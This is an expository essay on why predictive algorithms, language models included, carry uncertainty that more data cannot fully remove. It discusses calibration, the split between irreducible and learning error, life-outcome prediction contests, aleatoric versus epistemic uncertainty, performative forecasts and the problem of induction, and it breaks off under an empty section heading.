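# Inherent uncertainty in predictive algorithms and how far their outputs can be trusted

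## The claim that no predictive algorithm escapes uncertainty

A predictive algorithm uses past data to estimate something its users have not yet observed. This may be a future event, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, or a present fact, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Weather services, banks, courts and hospitals all use predictive algorithms. The language models behind chatbots are also predictive algorithms, since they produce text by predicting what comes next. All these algorithms make mistakes, and some researchers hold that no improvement in data or method will remove the uncertainty completely.

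The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. The guidelines, written to settle which software counts as AI under European law, exclude very simple predictors, such as a program that uses last week's average temperature as its forecast for tomorrow. That program is still a predictive algorithm. It calculates the average exactly, but using that average to estimate tomorrow's temperature introduces uncertainty.

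### Why a sorting program is not uncertain in the same way

The Commission classes software that sorts or filters records as basic data processing because it follows fixed rules that people wrote. But the important difference between this software and a predictive algorithm is whether the right answer depends on anything outside the data, not whether the rules are fixed. The correct order of a list depends only on the list, so anyone can check the output at once by reading through it. A forecaster could write a fixed rule by hand, such as "if the barometer falls, expect rain", and it would be no more certain than one that a machine had learned.

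A mathematician can go further and prove the program correct for every possible list. *A bargain for mergesorts* (Cohen and Sakaguchi, 2024) does this for several versions of mergesort, an algorithm that sorts short pieces of a list and then merges them. Its proofs, checked in the proof assistant Coq, show that the output is always sorted and that items of equal rank stay in their original order.

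Sorting programs do fail in practice. *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019) notes that formal verification exposed a bug that could crash TimSort, the default sort in Java and Python. But the program was departing from its specification, and a programmer can find such a fault, fix it and prove that it is gone.

Nobody can give a proof of that kind for a readmission forecast, because the right answer is not in the input. The nearest equivalent comes from statistical learning theory, which *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains for philosophers. If cases arrive at random from one fixed probability distribution and a finished model is tested on N fresh cases, the probability that its success rate on the test differs from its true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Nδ²). This is a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 test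 cases and a difference of five percentage points, the upper limit is about 1.3%.

This guarantee is useful but much weaker than Cohen and Sakaguchi's. It applies to a rate, not to any particular case. It holds only before anyone draws the test cases, since an unlucky sample can still be misleading. It also no longer holds when the model is used on cases from a different distribution.

### A thousand hospital patients

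Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, as they leave hospital, on their chance of returning within 30 days, and the outcomes match the scores exactly.

| Score | Patients | Return within 30 days | Label with a 50% cut-off | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | no | 30 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | no | 60 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | yes | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | | 130 |

The scores here are as good as scores of this kind can be. They are calibrated, meaning that predicted rates match actual ones, so exactly 20% of patients with a 20% score return. But if a hospital labels everyone above 50% "yes" and the rest "no", it gets 130 labels wrong, even though the model has not malfunctioned.

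A nurse who sees "20%" has *reported uncertainty*, which reaches the user in usable form as a probability, a range, a set of options or an admission of ignorance. A nurse who sees only "no" for the same patient faces *hidden uncertainty*, which the output leaves out or understates. A patient with a 5% chance of returning, a quarter of the first patient's, also gets the label "no".

### The argument of Wortman Vaughan and Wallach

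Eight days before the 2016 American presidential election, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, two computer scientists at Microsoft Research, argued in *The Inescapability of Uncertainty* (2016) that we will never fully escape this sort of uncertainty, however clever the algorithms and however large the data.

Every predictive system relies on assumptions about its data or its use, for instance that future conditions will resemble past ones or that no user is trying to subvert it. These assumptions rarely fit reality perfectly. The predictions are often useful anyway, but banks learned in the financial collapse how harmful it can be to build a model on the wrong assumption that an asset's past behaviour is a good guide to its future. Assumptions about fairness can go wrong too. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach cite a system that courts used to predict reoffending. Its designers made sure that a given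 risk level meant the same probability of reoffending for black and white defendants, but ProPublica's journalists found that black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled medium or high risk. The designers' definition of fairness made a disparity of this kind mathematically unavoidable.

Collective human behaviour is hard to predict because many factors drive it, and the ways they interact keep changing. People may also change their behaviour in response to a prediction. Voters who learn that their candidate is nearly sure to win may stay at home, and if enough of them do, the candidate loses. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach suggest that something similar happened in the Brexit referendum, though they offer only anecdotes. The mechanism is still real, and Grote and colleagues call it performativity, meaning that using a model changes the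 data it is supposed to predict. Performativity can also make a forecast come true, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts the run that ruins it.

Their remaining point is that a forecast can look more precise than it is. When Clinton's forecast chance of victory rose from 78% to 80%, her prospects might have improved, or the change might have been a blip. A bathroom scale that reads to the nearest ounce doesn't show whether a pound lost since yesterday means anything, and a percentage can likewise look authoritative without good reason. Trump's victory did not necessarily show that an 80% forecast for Clinton was wrong.

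Wortman Vaughan and Wallach wanted designers of such systems to stop concealing assumptions and uncertainty, and to show users where the uncertainty comes from so that users can reason about it. They did not conclude that people should stop using the systems.

Much of this argument is persuasive, but its conclusion covers all predictive algorithms, while its examples come from elections, markets and criminal justice, where prediction is notoriously hard. It also uses "uncertainty" in several senses. The word can mean that some predictions will be wrong, that no single prediction is certain beforehand, or that a model's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong. People often confuse these claims, but they need different evidence, and the evidence since 2016 supports some more strongly than others.

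### Some predictions will be wrong

Models' error rates have to be measured, and they vary enormously with the task. Life outcomes are among the harder things to predict. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study whose participants' life outcomes hundreds of researchers had already tried to predict. They read the interviews alongside a standard decomposition of prediction error into its sources. The published version, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that researchers should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this type, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Forty interviews can suggest why predictions fail but cannot measure how much of the failure is permanent.

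Language models also make errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even state-of-the-art models still produce confident, plausible falsehoods, and attribute this partly to how models first learn to predict the next word.

None of this shows that errors must remain in every task. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome "unpredictable" without adding "from this information". Error that looks irreducible with today's survey answers may be reduced by a measurement that nobody has yet made. They expect that text prediction and machine translation can come closer to perfection than the prediction of behaviour, and they point out that rewording the question can change the task, since predicting *whether* someone will have a child is different from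 predicting *when*. Nobody can measure the best accuracy possible on a task, so nobody can tell how close a given method is to it. This counts equally against claims that a task is hopeless and promises that more data will eliminate its errors. It also means that the "never" in Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's argument, if it is a forecast about errors, goes beyond what past results on any task could establish.

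Yan and Rahal state their point in terms of two kinds of uncertainty that recur throughout this literature. People attribute *aleatoric* uncertainty to randomness in the process that produces the outcome, and *epistemic* uncertainty to information that the model or its user lacks. A patient's 20% risk might reflect pure accident, such as a fall on an icy step, or a fact missing from the record, such as that she lives alone.

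The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain that a die roll counts as random only for a model that does not track the motion in enough detail, whereas radioactive decay is random by physical law in standard quantum mechanics. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have used the two terms for so many different quantities that the distinction has become incoherent. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) belongs to the same growing body of criticism, which also holds that where uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it are separate questions. The terms are still useful for asking what sort of thing a prediction is missing, but they are poor tools for measuring it.

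### No single prediction is certain beforehand

It is possible to be sure that a set of predictions contains an error while having little doubt about any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the classic example, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg raised in 1961. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" is 99% likely to be true of each ticket, yet exactly one of the hundred statements is false. Conversely, a model that makes ten independent predictions, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, has about a 99% chance of getting all ten right, though none was certain in advance. So neither a perfect record nor a list of errors settles whether individual predictions are uncertain.

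The claim rests on an argument about learning from examples. A model generalises by induction from the cases it was trained on to new ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the standard view that nobody can ever prove the result of induction absolutely correct. Philosophers call the broader position fallibilism. Its strongest form, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that no belief is so well supported that it could not be false.

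*Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026) defends a narrower version that fits predictive algorithms well. It attributes fallibility to inductive inference itself rather than to human failings such as bad memory or careless reasoning, so a faster or more careful reasoner is fallible too. The chapter rejects the belief that enough effort will get round the problem, which it calls the "try-harder fallacy", and equally rejects the sceptical conclusion that nobody can affirm anything. It also restricts the thesis to contingent matters, so the thesis does not apply to theorems about mergesort.

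This argument supports Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's "never" better than their own examples do. But it applies to tomorrow's sunrise as much as to tomorrow's stock prices, and it doesn't show how large the uncertainty is in either case. A hospital can't use it to tell whether a particular patient's risk is 5% or 60%.

The claim also concerns evidence, not anyone's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) distinguishes psychological certainty, which is being supremely convinced, from epistemic certainty, which a belief has when it has the highest possible epistemic standing. A doctor can be psychologically certain that a patient won't need to return to hospital, even if the patient is readmitted a week later.

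### The estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong

The hospital example assumed that the scores were correct. Had the model given its top hundred patients 90% instead of 60%, the labels would be the same and 130 of them would still be wrong, but the scores would also mislead, because they would predict 90 returns among those patients when only 60 occurred. A model's probabilities reflect design choices that people made with incomplete knowledge, and Bickford Smith and colleagues note that there is no general guarantee that those probabilities match reality. Haußmann and colleagues add that most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only on the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. When that assumption fails, only some methods detect the change.

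In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. For the 87 that survived an audit, its average forecast of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes. It settled nine, or 10.3%. Its single forecast of 90% failed, which by itself proves little, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. The overall gap is stronger evidence that the forecasts were too high, although some of it may come from selection, because a list of problems that a model rates highly will tend to include those it has overrated. The forecasts were still of some use for ranking, as the model settled problems it had rated at 75% or above about three times as often as the others.

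A model's stated confidence can be too low or too high. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that when models had to name the author of a text, Anthropic's Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence but was right 5% of the time.

A model's overconfidence also varies from task to task. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time when it gave an answer roughly 98% confidence. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the same model's average confidence on that task was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while other models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by as much as 29 points. Matching averages is a lenient test, since too much confidence on some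 answers can cancel out too little on others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better.

An estimate of uncertainty may be accurate or inaccurate, and only testing it on the task in question can show which. This complicates Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's remedy, because a system can report uncertainty but greatly understate it. If a system displays "98%" beside answers that are right 82% of the time, its error rate is 18%, not the 2% it implies.

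### Reliance and trust

*Reliance* means acting on an output as if it were good enough for the purpose, without assuming anything about the motives of its source. Trust, in the everyday sense, usually includes an assumption about motives. For example, a patient trusts a surgeon partly because the surgeon seems to care how the operation turns out. Philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to trust a program in this way, but a hospital can rely on a readmission score without settling that question.

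Reliance does not require certainty either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes used "moral certainty" for certainty sufficient for the conduct of ordinary life, even though the belief may, absolutely speaking, be false. Many uses of a prediction require less certainty than that. If the hospital telephones each of the hundred patients with a 60% predicted risk of returning to check on their recovery, it will call 40 people who would not have returned, but the calls may still be well worth making.

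## Error that more data cannot remove

The hospital that telephones its hundred highest-risk patients could skip 40 of the calls if it knew which ones. More records may help if the model learned badly from the ones it had, but even a million more of the same kind won't separate those 40 patients from the other 60 if the two groups differ only in ways the records leave out.

### Two parts of a prediction error

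A standard piece of statistics separates these two cases, and Lundberg and colleagues built their study of life outcomes on it. Write X for a person's features, meaning the recorded facts that a model works from, Y for the outcome, and f(X) for the prediction of a model trained on some sample. Now group together all the people whose features are exactly the same. The model has to give everyone in a group the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the group's mean outcome, written E(Y | X). The expected squared error then splits in two:

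E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E(Y | X))²] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first term on the right is the *irreducible error*, which measures how widely people's outcomes spread around their group's mean. It does not contain the prediction f(X), so no learning method can change it. The other term is the *learning error*, which measures how far the model's predictions fall from the true group means. These two terms make up the whole error because outcomes above a group's mean balance those below it, so in new cases people's deviations from the mean are uncorrelated with the model's mistakes.

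Suppose the record only sorts the thousand hospital patients into three groups, with return rates of 5%, 20% and 60%. If a return counts as 1 and no return as 0, the variance in a group with return rate p is p(1 − p), which gives 0.0475, 0.16 and 0.24. The average of these, weighted by group size, is the irreducible error, 0.1005. A model that scores the hundred highest-risk patients at 90% instead of 60% adds a learning error of 0.3² for a tenth of the patients, or 0.009 overall.

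Suppose that nurses start recording who lives alone. Of the 300 patients with a 20% risk, 100 live alone and 50 of them return, while only 10 of the other 200 do. The total is still 60 returns, but the hospital can now distinguish patients with a 50% risk from those with a 5% risk, and the irreducible error for all 1,000 patients falls to 0.0870.

| Model | Irreducible error | Learning error | Total | R² |
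|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rates for the three groups | 0.1005 | 0 | 0.1005 | 0.21 |
| Top group scored at 90% | 0.1005 | 0.0090 | 0.1095 | 0.14 |
| Exact rates, with "lives alone" recorded | 0.0870 | 0 | 0.0870 | 0.32 |

The last column gives R², the share of squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the overall average for everyone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the average scores 0. The best possible predictor for the original record scores only 0.21, so a low R² does not by itself mean the model was badly trained.

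"More data" can therefore mean more cases or more features. More cases reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. More features can lower the irreducible error and never raise it, but they may raise the learning error because they divide the same cases among more groups. Twenty yes-or-no features allow over a million groups, most of which will contain no patients.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

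The best-known attempt to measure how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around 2000, which deliberately included many births to unmarried mothers. The survey collected data on the families at the child's birth and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. For the Challenge, 160 teams submitted models that used this data to predict six outcomes at age 15.

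One outcome was the child's self-reported average grade in English, history, mathematics and science, on a scale from 1 to 4. The teams had 12,942 features and 2,121 training cases. The best model reached an R² of 0.19 on families that the organisers had held back for testing. The best scores for other outcomes ranged from 0.23 for material hardship to 0.03 for job lay-offs.

Some of this failure must be learning error. Lundberg and colleagues point out that if every feature had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed them to combine only in pairs, a linear model would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from about two thousand children. But we can't tell from the score of 0.19 how the remaining error divides between the two terms.

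### What the interviews found

Lundberg's team looked for the sources of the error by holding 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were far above or far below the best model's prediction. The interviewer who led each conversation knew neither the prediction nor the grade, and a colleague who knew the grade asked further questions at the end.

Some children's lives changed after the last survey available to the models. Bella's parents were married and employed, and her mother remembered a happy childhood. Then her father died. By 15 Bella was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the one term whose grades the study used, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted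 a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother stopped him from working in the basement.

In other cases the relevant facts existed by age 9, but the survey had not asked about them. Lola did better than predicted, and interviews revealed that an elderly neighbour had looked after her before school and that her grandparents had given her an address in a better school district. The survey had also recorded some facts too coarsely. At 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. She later described physical fights and being put out of the house, but a model could not distinguish her from a child whose mother was slightly distant.

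These stories explain the errors plausibly, but only after the fact, and the families were chosen largely because the model had predicted their outcomes badly. Almost any life contains something that could account for a bad year at school. Charles's case is among the more convincing, since his grades fell and rose with the arrangement he blamed. In Bella's case, nobody can know what would have happened had her father lived, and many bereaved children stay in school. The interviews also produced no short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. One boy benefited a good deal from a landlord who built him a gym in the basement, but asking every child about such things would add a feature that mattered for almost none of them.

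The error from later events also depends on when the prediction is made. Nobody could have recorded Charles's basement when he was 9, but a teacher predicting his grades a week before the end of term could have.

### Wider and larger attempts

Six outcomes are a small sample. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same survey to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for height and 0.53 for household income.

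The complicated models contributed very little of this. Cantrell and colleagues compared each one with a regression on a single feature, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. For height the gain was about 0.3, but a regression on two features, the child's sex and height at age 9, did nearly as well as the best of the thousands of models. These results come from half of the survey's families and fairly conventional methods, and Cantrell and colleagues leave open whether newer models, trained in advance on many other tables of data, would do better.

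*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some models were trained on a survey, with known outcomes for 987 people, and others on government registers covering the whole population, with data on about four million people.

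The best model trained on the small survey predicted births better than the best model trained on the registers. The survey model found 66% of the people who went on to have a child, and 91% of its picks were right. The register model found 64%, but only 55% of its picks were right. Part of the gap arises because births were more common in the survey sample, but the register model still had the larger squared error when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. The survey's great advantage was that it included people's answers about whether they intended to have a child. A model using only that answer did better than most of the survey entries. With the register data, performance had almost stopped improving by about 100,000 training cases, so the remaining millions added little.

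They also tried to estimate how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intention and chance, with chance affecting conception in a given month, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. A model given age, partnership and intention could therefore be wrong only through chance. For a simulated population like the survey's, it reached an F1 score between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the assumptions about contraceptive failure. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of births the model predicted with the share of its predicted births that happened. The best model on the real survey data scored 0.76.

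The simulation gets around Yan and Rahal's point that nobody can measure the best possible accuracy, but only by assuming how births come about. The true limit could be lower, since the simulation leaves out luck in work and relationships and assumes people never change their minds. It could also be higher, because some of what the simulation treats as luck may reflect measurable genes or exposures. Even so, Sivak and colleagues think much of the resulting error will remain irreducible in practice, since removing it would take biological measurements that nobody is likely to have.

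### What a failed contest can establish

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the Fragile Families Challenge cannot support the conclusion that lives are inherently unpredictable. A low score on a benchmark, a shared test on which researchers compare their models, shows a limit on how predictable the phenomenon is only if two conditions hold. First, the models must be varied enough, and the training data large enough, for the best entry to come close to the best possible predictor. Second, the low score must not result from missing features or a poorly chosen outcome.

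The 160 teams partly met the first condition by trying most of the methods then available. But 4,242 families, split between training and testing, are a small sample for 12,942 features. The interviews suggest that the second condition was not met, because they found relevant facts that the survey had missed. The families were also poorer than average, and the children were at a volatile age. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Zheng and Cheng's study of people in their forties, where the R² for hourly wages (on a logarithmic scale) reached 0.53, and work by Perdomo and colleagues that accurately predicted which students would drop out of school.

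The Dutch contest is evidence against part of this objection. The score stopped rising at 100,000 cases, although four million were available, so a shortage of cases is probably not the main problem, at least for the methods that people tried. But the contest strengthens the point about missing features, because one question about people's intentions improved predictions more than millions of extra records did. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw a narrower conclusion, that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young people and marginalised groups. The evidence supports this conclusion well, and it is enough to worry an agency that wants to use such predictions now, even if better data might one day improve them.

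### Forecasts that change the outcome

The decomposition rests on the assumption that the prediction does not affect the outcome. This assumption fails when people act on a forecast, as when voters stay home because their candidate looks certain to win. Such *performative prediction* affects what it means for a predictor to be the best possible, as an epidemic shows.

Suppose a disease would infect 10,000 people a month if nobody took precautions, and every two infections in the published forecast frighten people enough to prevent one. A forecast of F then leads to 10,000 − F/2 infections. A forecaster who publishes 10,000 sees 5,000 infections. If she publishes 5,000 the next month, people relax and 7,500 fall ill. If she keeps using each month's infection count as the next month's forecast, her forecasts will be 7,500, 6,250, 6,875 and so on, approaching 6,667, where the forecast matches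 the number of infections it leads to. She could have calculated that figure at the start if she had known how people would respond.

A different response to the forecast can make every published number wrong. Suppose the government closes schools whenever the forecast is above 6,000 infections. There will be 2,000 infections if the schools close and 10,000 if they stay open. Any forecast above 6,000 is then too high, any other forecast is too low, and the error is always at least 4,000. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the disease and the government could not publish a correct number. She could still write down the correct number in private, or publish a conditional forecast, such as 10,000 infections if the schools stay open.

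More data from past months will not solve this problem, because they describe how people behaved under the forecasts published then. The size of the error is also a poor guide to the value of the forecast. The forecaster who published 10,000 and saw 5,000 was badly wrong by the usual measure, but publishing her forecast halved the epidemic.

### What the error is irreducible relative to

Lundberg and colleagues use "irreducible" for the error that remains when the outcome and the set of features are fixed. Changing either one creates a new prediction task with its own irreducible error. In the hospital, for example, the irreducible error fell when the nurses added one question.

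Irreducible error in this sense can exist even if nothing in the world is random. Suppose that recorded and unrecorded facts together fully determine whether each patient returns. Patients with the same record will still have different outcomes if their unrecorded facts differ in ways that affect whether they return. Outcomes within the group then vary, so the irreducible error is greater than zero.

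Even in a deterministic world, measurements have limited precision, and in some systems this limits how far ahead a forecaster can predict. One example is a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. The rule involves no chance, but each step doubles any error in the starting value. If the forecaster knows the starting value to within a thousandth, her forecast is useless after about ten steps. A measurement a thousand times more precise gives her only about ten more. This sensitivity to small errors is called chaos, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one reason why short-term prediction can succeed in systems where long-term prediction is impossible.

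If records contain enough features to make every patient unique, each group contains one person with one outcome, so in a deterministic world the irreducible error is zero. But the hospital then has no other patients with the same record from whom to learn what that outcome will be. The error has moved from the irreducible term of the decomposition to the other term, and the predictions may be no better.

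*Aleatoric* uncertainty, the kind that people attribute to randomness in the process, also depends on the features. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty left for somebody who knows the true distribution of outcomes for each set of features. It adds that measuring more features can reduce this uncertainty, but collecting more cases of the same kind cannot. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and treats the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a decision about where to stop refining a model, rather than a property of the world.

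Which error more data can't remove depends on the features a hospital chooses, but the hospital has less freedom than this may suggest. Once it has chosen its features, the spread of outcomes among patients who share them is a fact about those patients that the hospital can't choose. According to standard quantum mechanics, some events, such as radioactive decay, would stay random whatever features anyone added.

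### When one observation is worth more than a million

Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more cases can't reduce, and many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that they can. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young uses an example with a few coins to prove that this definition conflicts with the field's standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty.

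Somebody tosses a fair coin and hides the result, J, which is 0 or 1. Cases come from two regions. In region A, each label is the result of a new coin toss, independent of J. In region B, every label equals J. All the training data come from region A, and the task is to predict a label in region B.

Suppose a treatment either cures every child or cures none, while adults recover half the time in either case. A trial that recruits only adults will never show what the treatment does for children. The best forecast for a child is still 50% after ten adults or ten million, whereas treating a single child would settle the question.

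The standard measure divides the total uncertainty about a label into two parts. The aleatoric part is what would remain for somebody who knew J, and the epistemic part is what learning J would remove. Here the total is one bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin flip. Somebody who knew J would have no uncertainty, so by the measure the whole bit is epistemic. But no amount of training data reduces it, so by the definition it must be aleatoric, which contradicts the measure.

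Young replaces the two categories with three by splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source can remove. A team whose system reports a single figure for epistemic uncertainty can't tell from it whether to collect more of the same data or data from a different source. In the medical example, collecting more of the same data means recruiting more adults for no benefit.

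The construction is extreme, since real training data are rarely so uninformative. But Young shows that the problem remains when region B is merely rare. If one training case in 10,000 comes from region B, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. It also allows two models to fit the training data equally well and disagree about every child, an example of predictive multiplicity.

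In the terms of the earlier decomposition, all the error in Young's example is learning error, because the best possible predictor for region B would give the right label every time. Even unlimited data can therefore leave learning error as well as irreducible error if the data come from the wrong place.

A natural reply is that "reducible" was only ever supposed to mean reducible by some data or other. Young accepts that this avoids the contradiction but says that it gives up the original definition, because whether uncertainty is reducible now depends on which data somebody is able to collect. Young adds that the literal definition survives in working systems whatever researchers say about it. Some programs respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more cases of the usual kind, and some researchers test an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it shrinks as the dataset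 grows. (Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble of models, a common estimate of this uncertainty, can fall to zero while the uncertainty remains.)

In another of Young's examples, new data turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without changing the forecast. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and tries to predict the second. Knowing the first would not help, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Now a sensor reports whether the two coins match. The forecast for the second coin is still 50%, but anyone who learned the first coin could now work out the second, so the same bit of uncertainty is now entirely epistemic.

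### Whether to keep the two terms

Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty altogether. They start from a decision and a loss, which measures how bad each possible mistake would be. They define a model's uncertainty as the loss a user would expect from the best available action, based on the model's predictions. If the loss is squared error, the uncertainty about a patient with a 20% risk is the variance, 0.16. If the loss is logarithmic, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, the uncertainty is the entropy, about 0.72 bits. Two people with different decisions to make may therefore need different measures of uncertainty about the same patient.

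On this view, the reducible part is how much new data can be expected to lower that cost. Calculating it requires specifying the cost, the learning method and how the new data will be gathered. The method of gathering matters in Young's coin example, where collecting adults and collecting children give completely different answers. Bickford Smith and colleagues also advise against dwelling on what would remain after infinite data, because nobody has infinite data. Estimating what the next batch would achieve is more useful, although even that estimate relies on a model of what the batch will contain.

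Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, add that researchers' definitions contradict each other even in very simple cases. Suppose a model has narrowed the chance of an event to either 0% or 100% but not determined which, as with Young's hidden coin. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who measure it by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to its minimum for those who measure it by how many possibilities remain. Researchers also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error however many data points are added. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others deny this because a curve could.

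Conversation further blurs the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the question has several correct answers, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty look epistemic. Estimates of the two are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

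Even so, Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the distinction is useful in training, particularly for choosing which new cases to label, and that the terms quickly convey what a method is for. They would keep the terms but ask anyone who uses them to define them exactly. *JUCAL* does this when it ties the aleatoric part to a given set of features. Sivak and colleagues needed the distinction to explain which part of the luck in their simulation might be removed by advances in biology.

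This more modest defence is persuasive. Young's proof rules out one definition of epistemic uncertainty, but it relies on the difference between a coin that has already landed and one that has not yet been tossed, so it can hardly show that the difference is meaningless. The terms cause trouble when people treat them as permanent labels and take "aleatoric" to mean that looking further is pointless. A hospital with a patient at 20% risk can avoid this by asking what it could learn from more records like hers, from a new question on the form, and from patients it has never admitted.

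## What training leaves undecided

A hospital that uses records of past patients to make predictions about new ones must assume that the new patients resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about what could justify such an assumption.

### Hume's problem

Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. In 1739 David Hume asked what argument could support this step, which seems to rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot establish the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Experience cannot establish it either, because expecting the principle to hold in future on the grounds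 that it has held so far already assumes the principle.

Hume's problem of induction is more worrying than fallibilism, which is only the view that a well-supported prediction might be wrong. If Hume was right, nobody can show without circular reasoning that such predictions are even likely to be correct.

Nelson Goodman raised a further difficulty in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if somebody observes it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first seen in 2101. Even if the future resembles the past, the observations don't settle in which respects, so somebody has to decide.

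### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are machine learning's version of Hume's argument. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories, from tasty every day to never tasty, and 128 possible methods of prediction.

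The method that always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The method that predicts each day will be the opposite of the day before has the same tally, though from different histories. Every method has this tally because, once the method is fixed, each pattern of right and wrong guesses matches exactly one history. Each of the 128 methods is therefore wrong half the time on average over the eight histories.

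The full theorems extend this to classifying cases that were not in the training data. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent without any assumptions about the world. Without such assumptions, using cross-validation to choose the method that performs best on held-out data would be no more justified than choosing the one that performs worst. He defended a similar conclusion much later in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

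The weak point is averaging over all eight histories with equal weight. With equal weights, the third morning is as likely to be bad as tasty, whether the first two were both tasty or both bad. This amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, so no method beats guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified these equal weights, and that his critics were wrong to accept the burden of justifying different ones.

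A weaker result holds without any weights. For every method that turns data into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Every such method therefore has an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, that suits only some situations.

### Why assumptions need not be arbitrary

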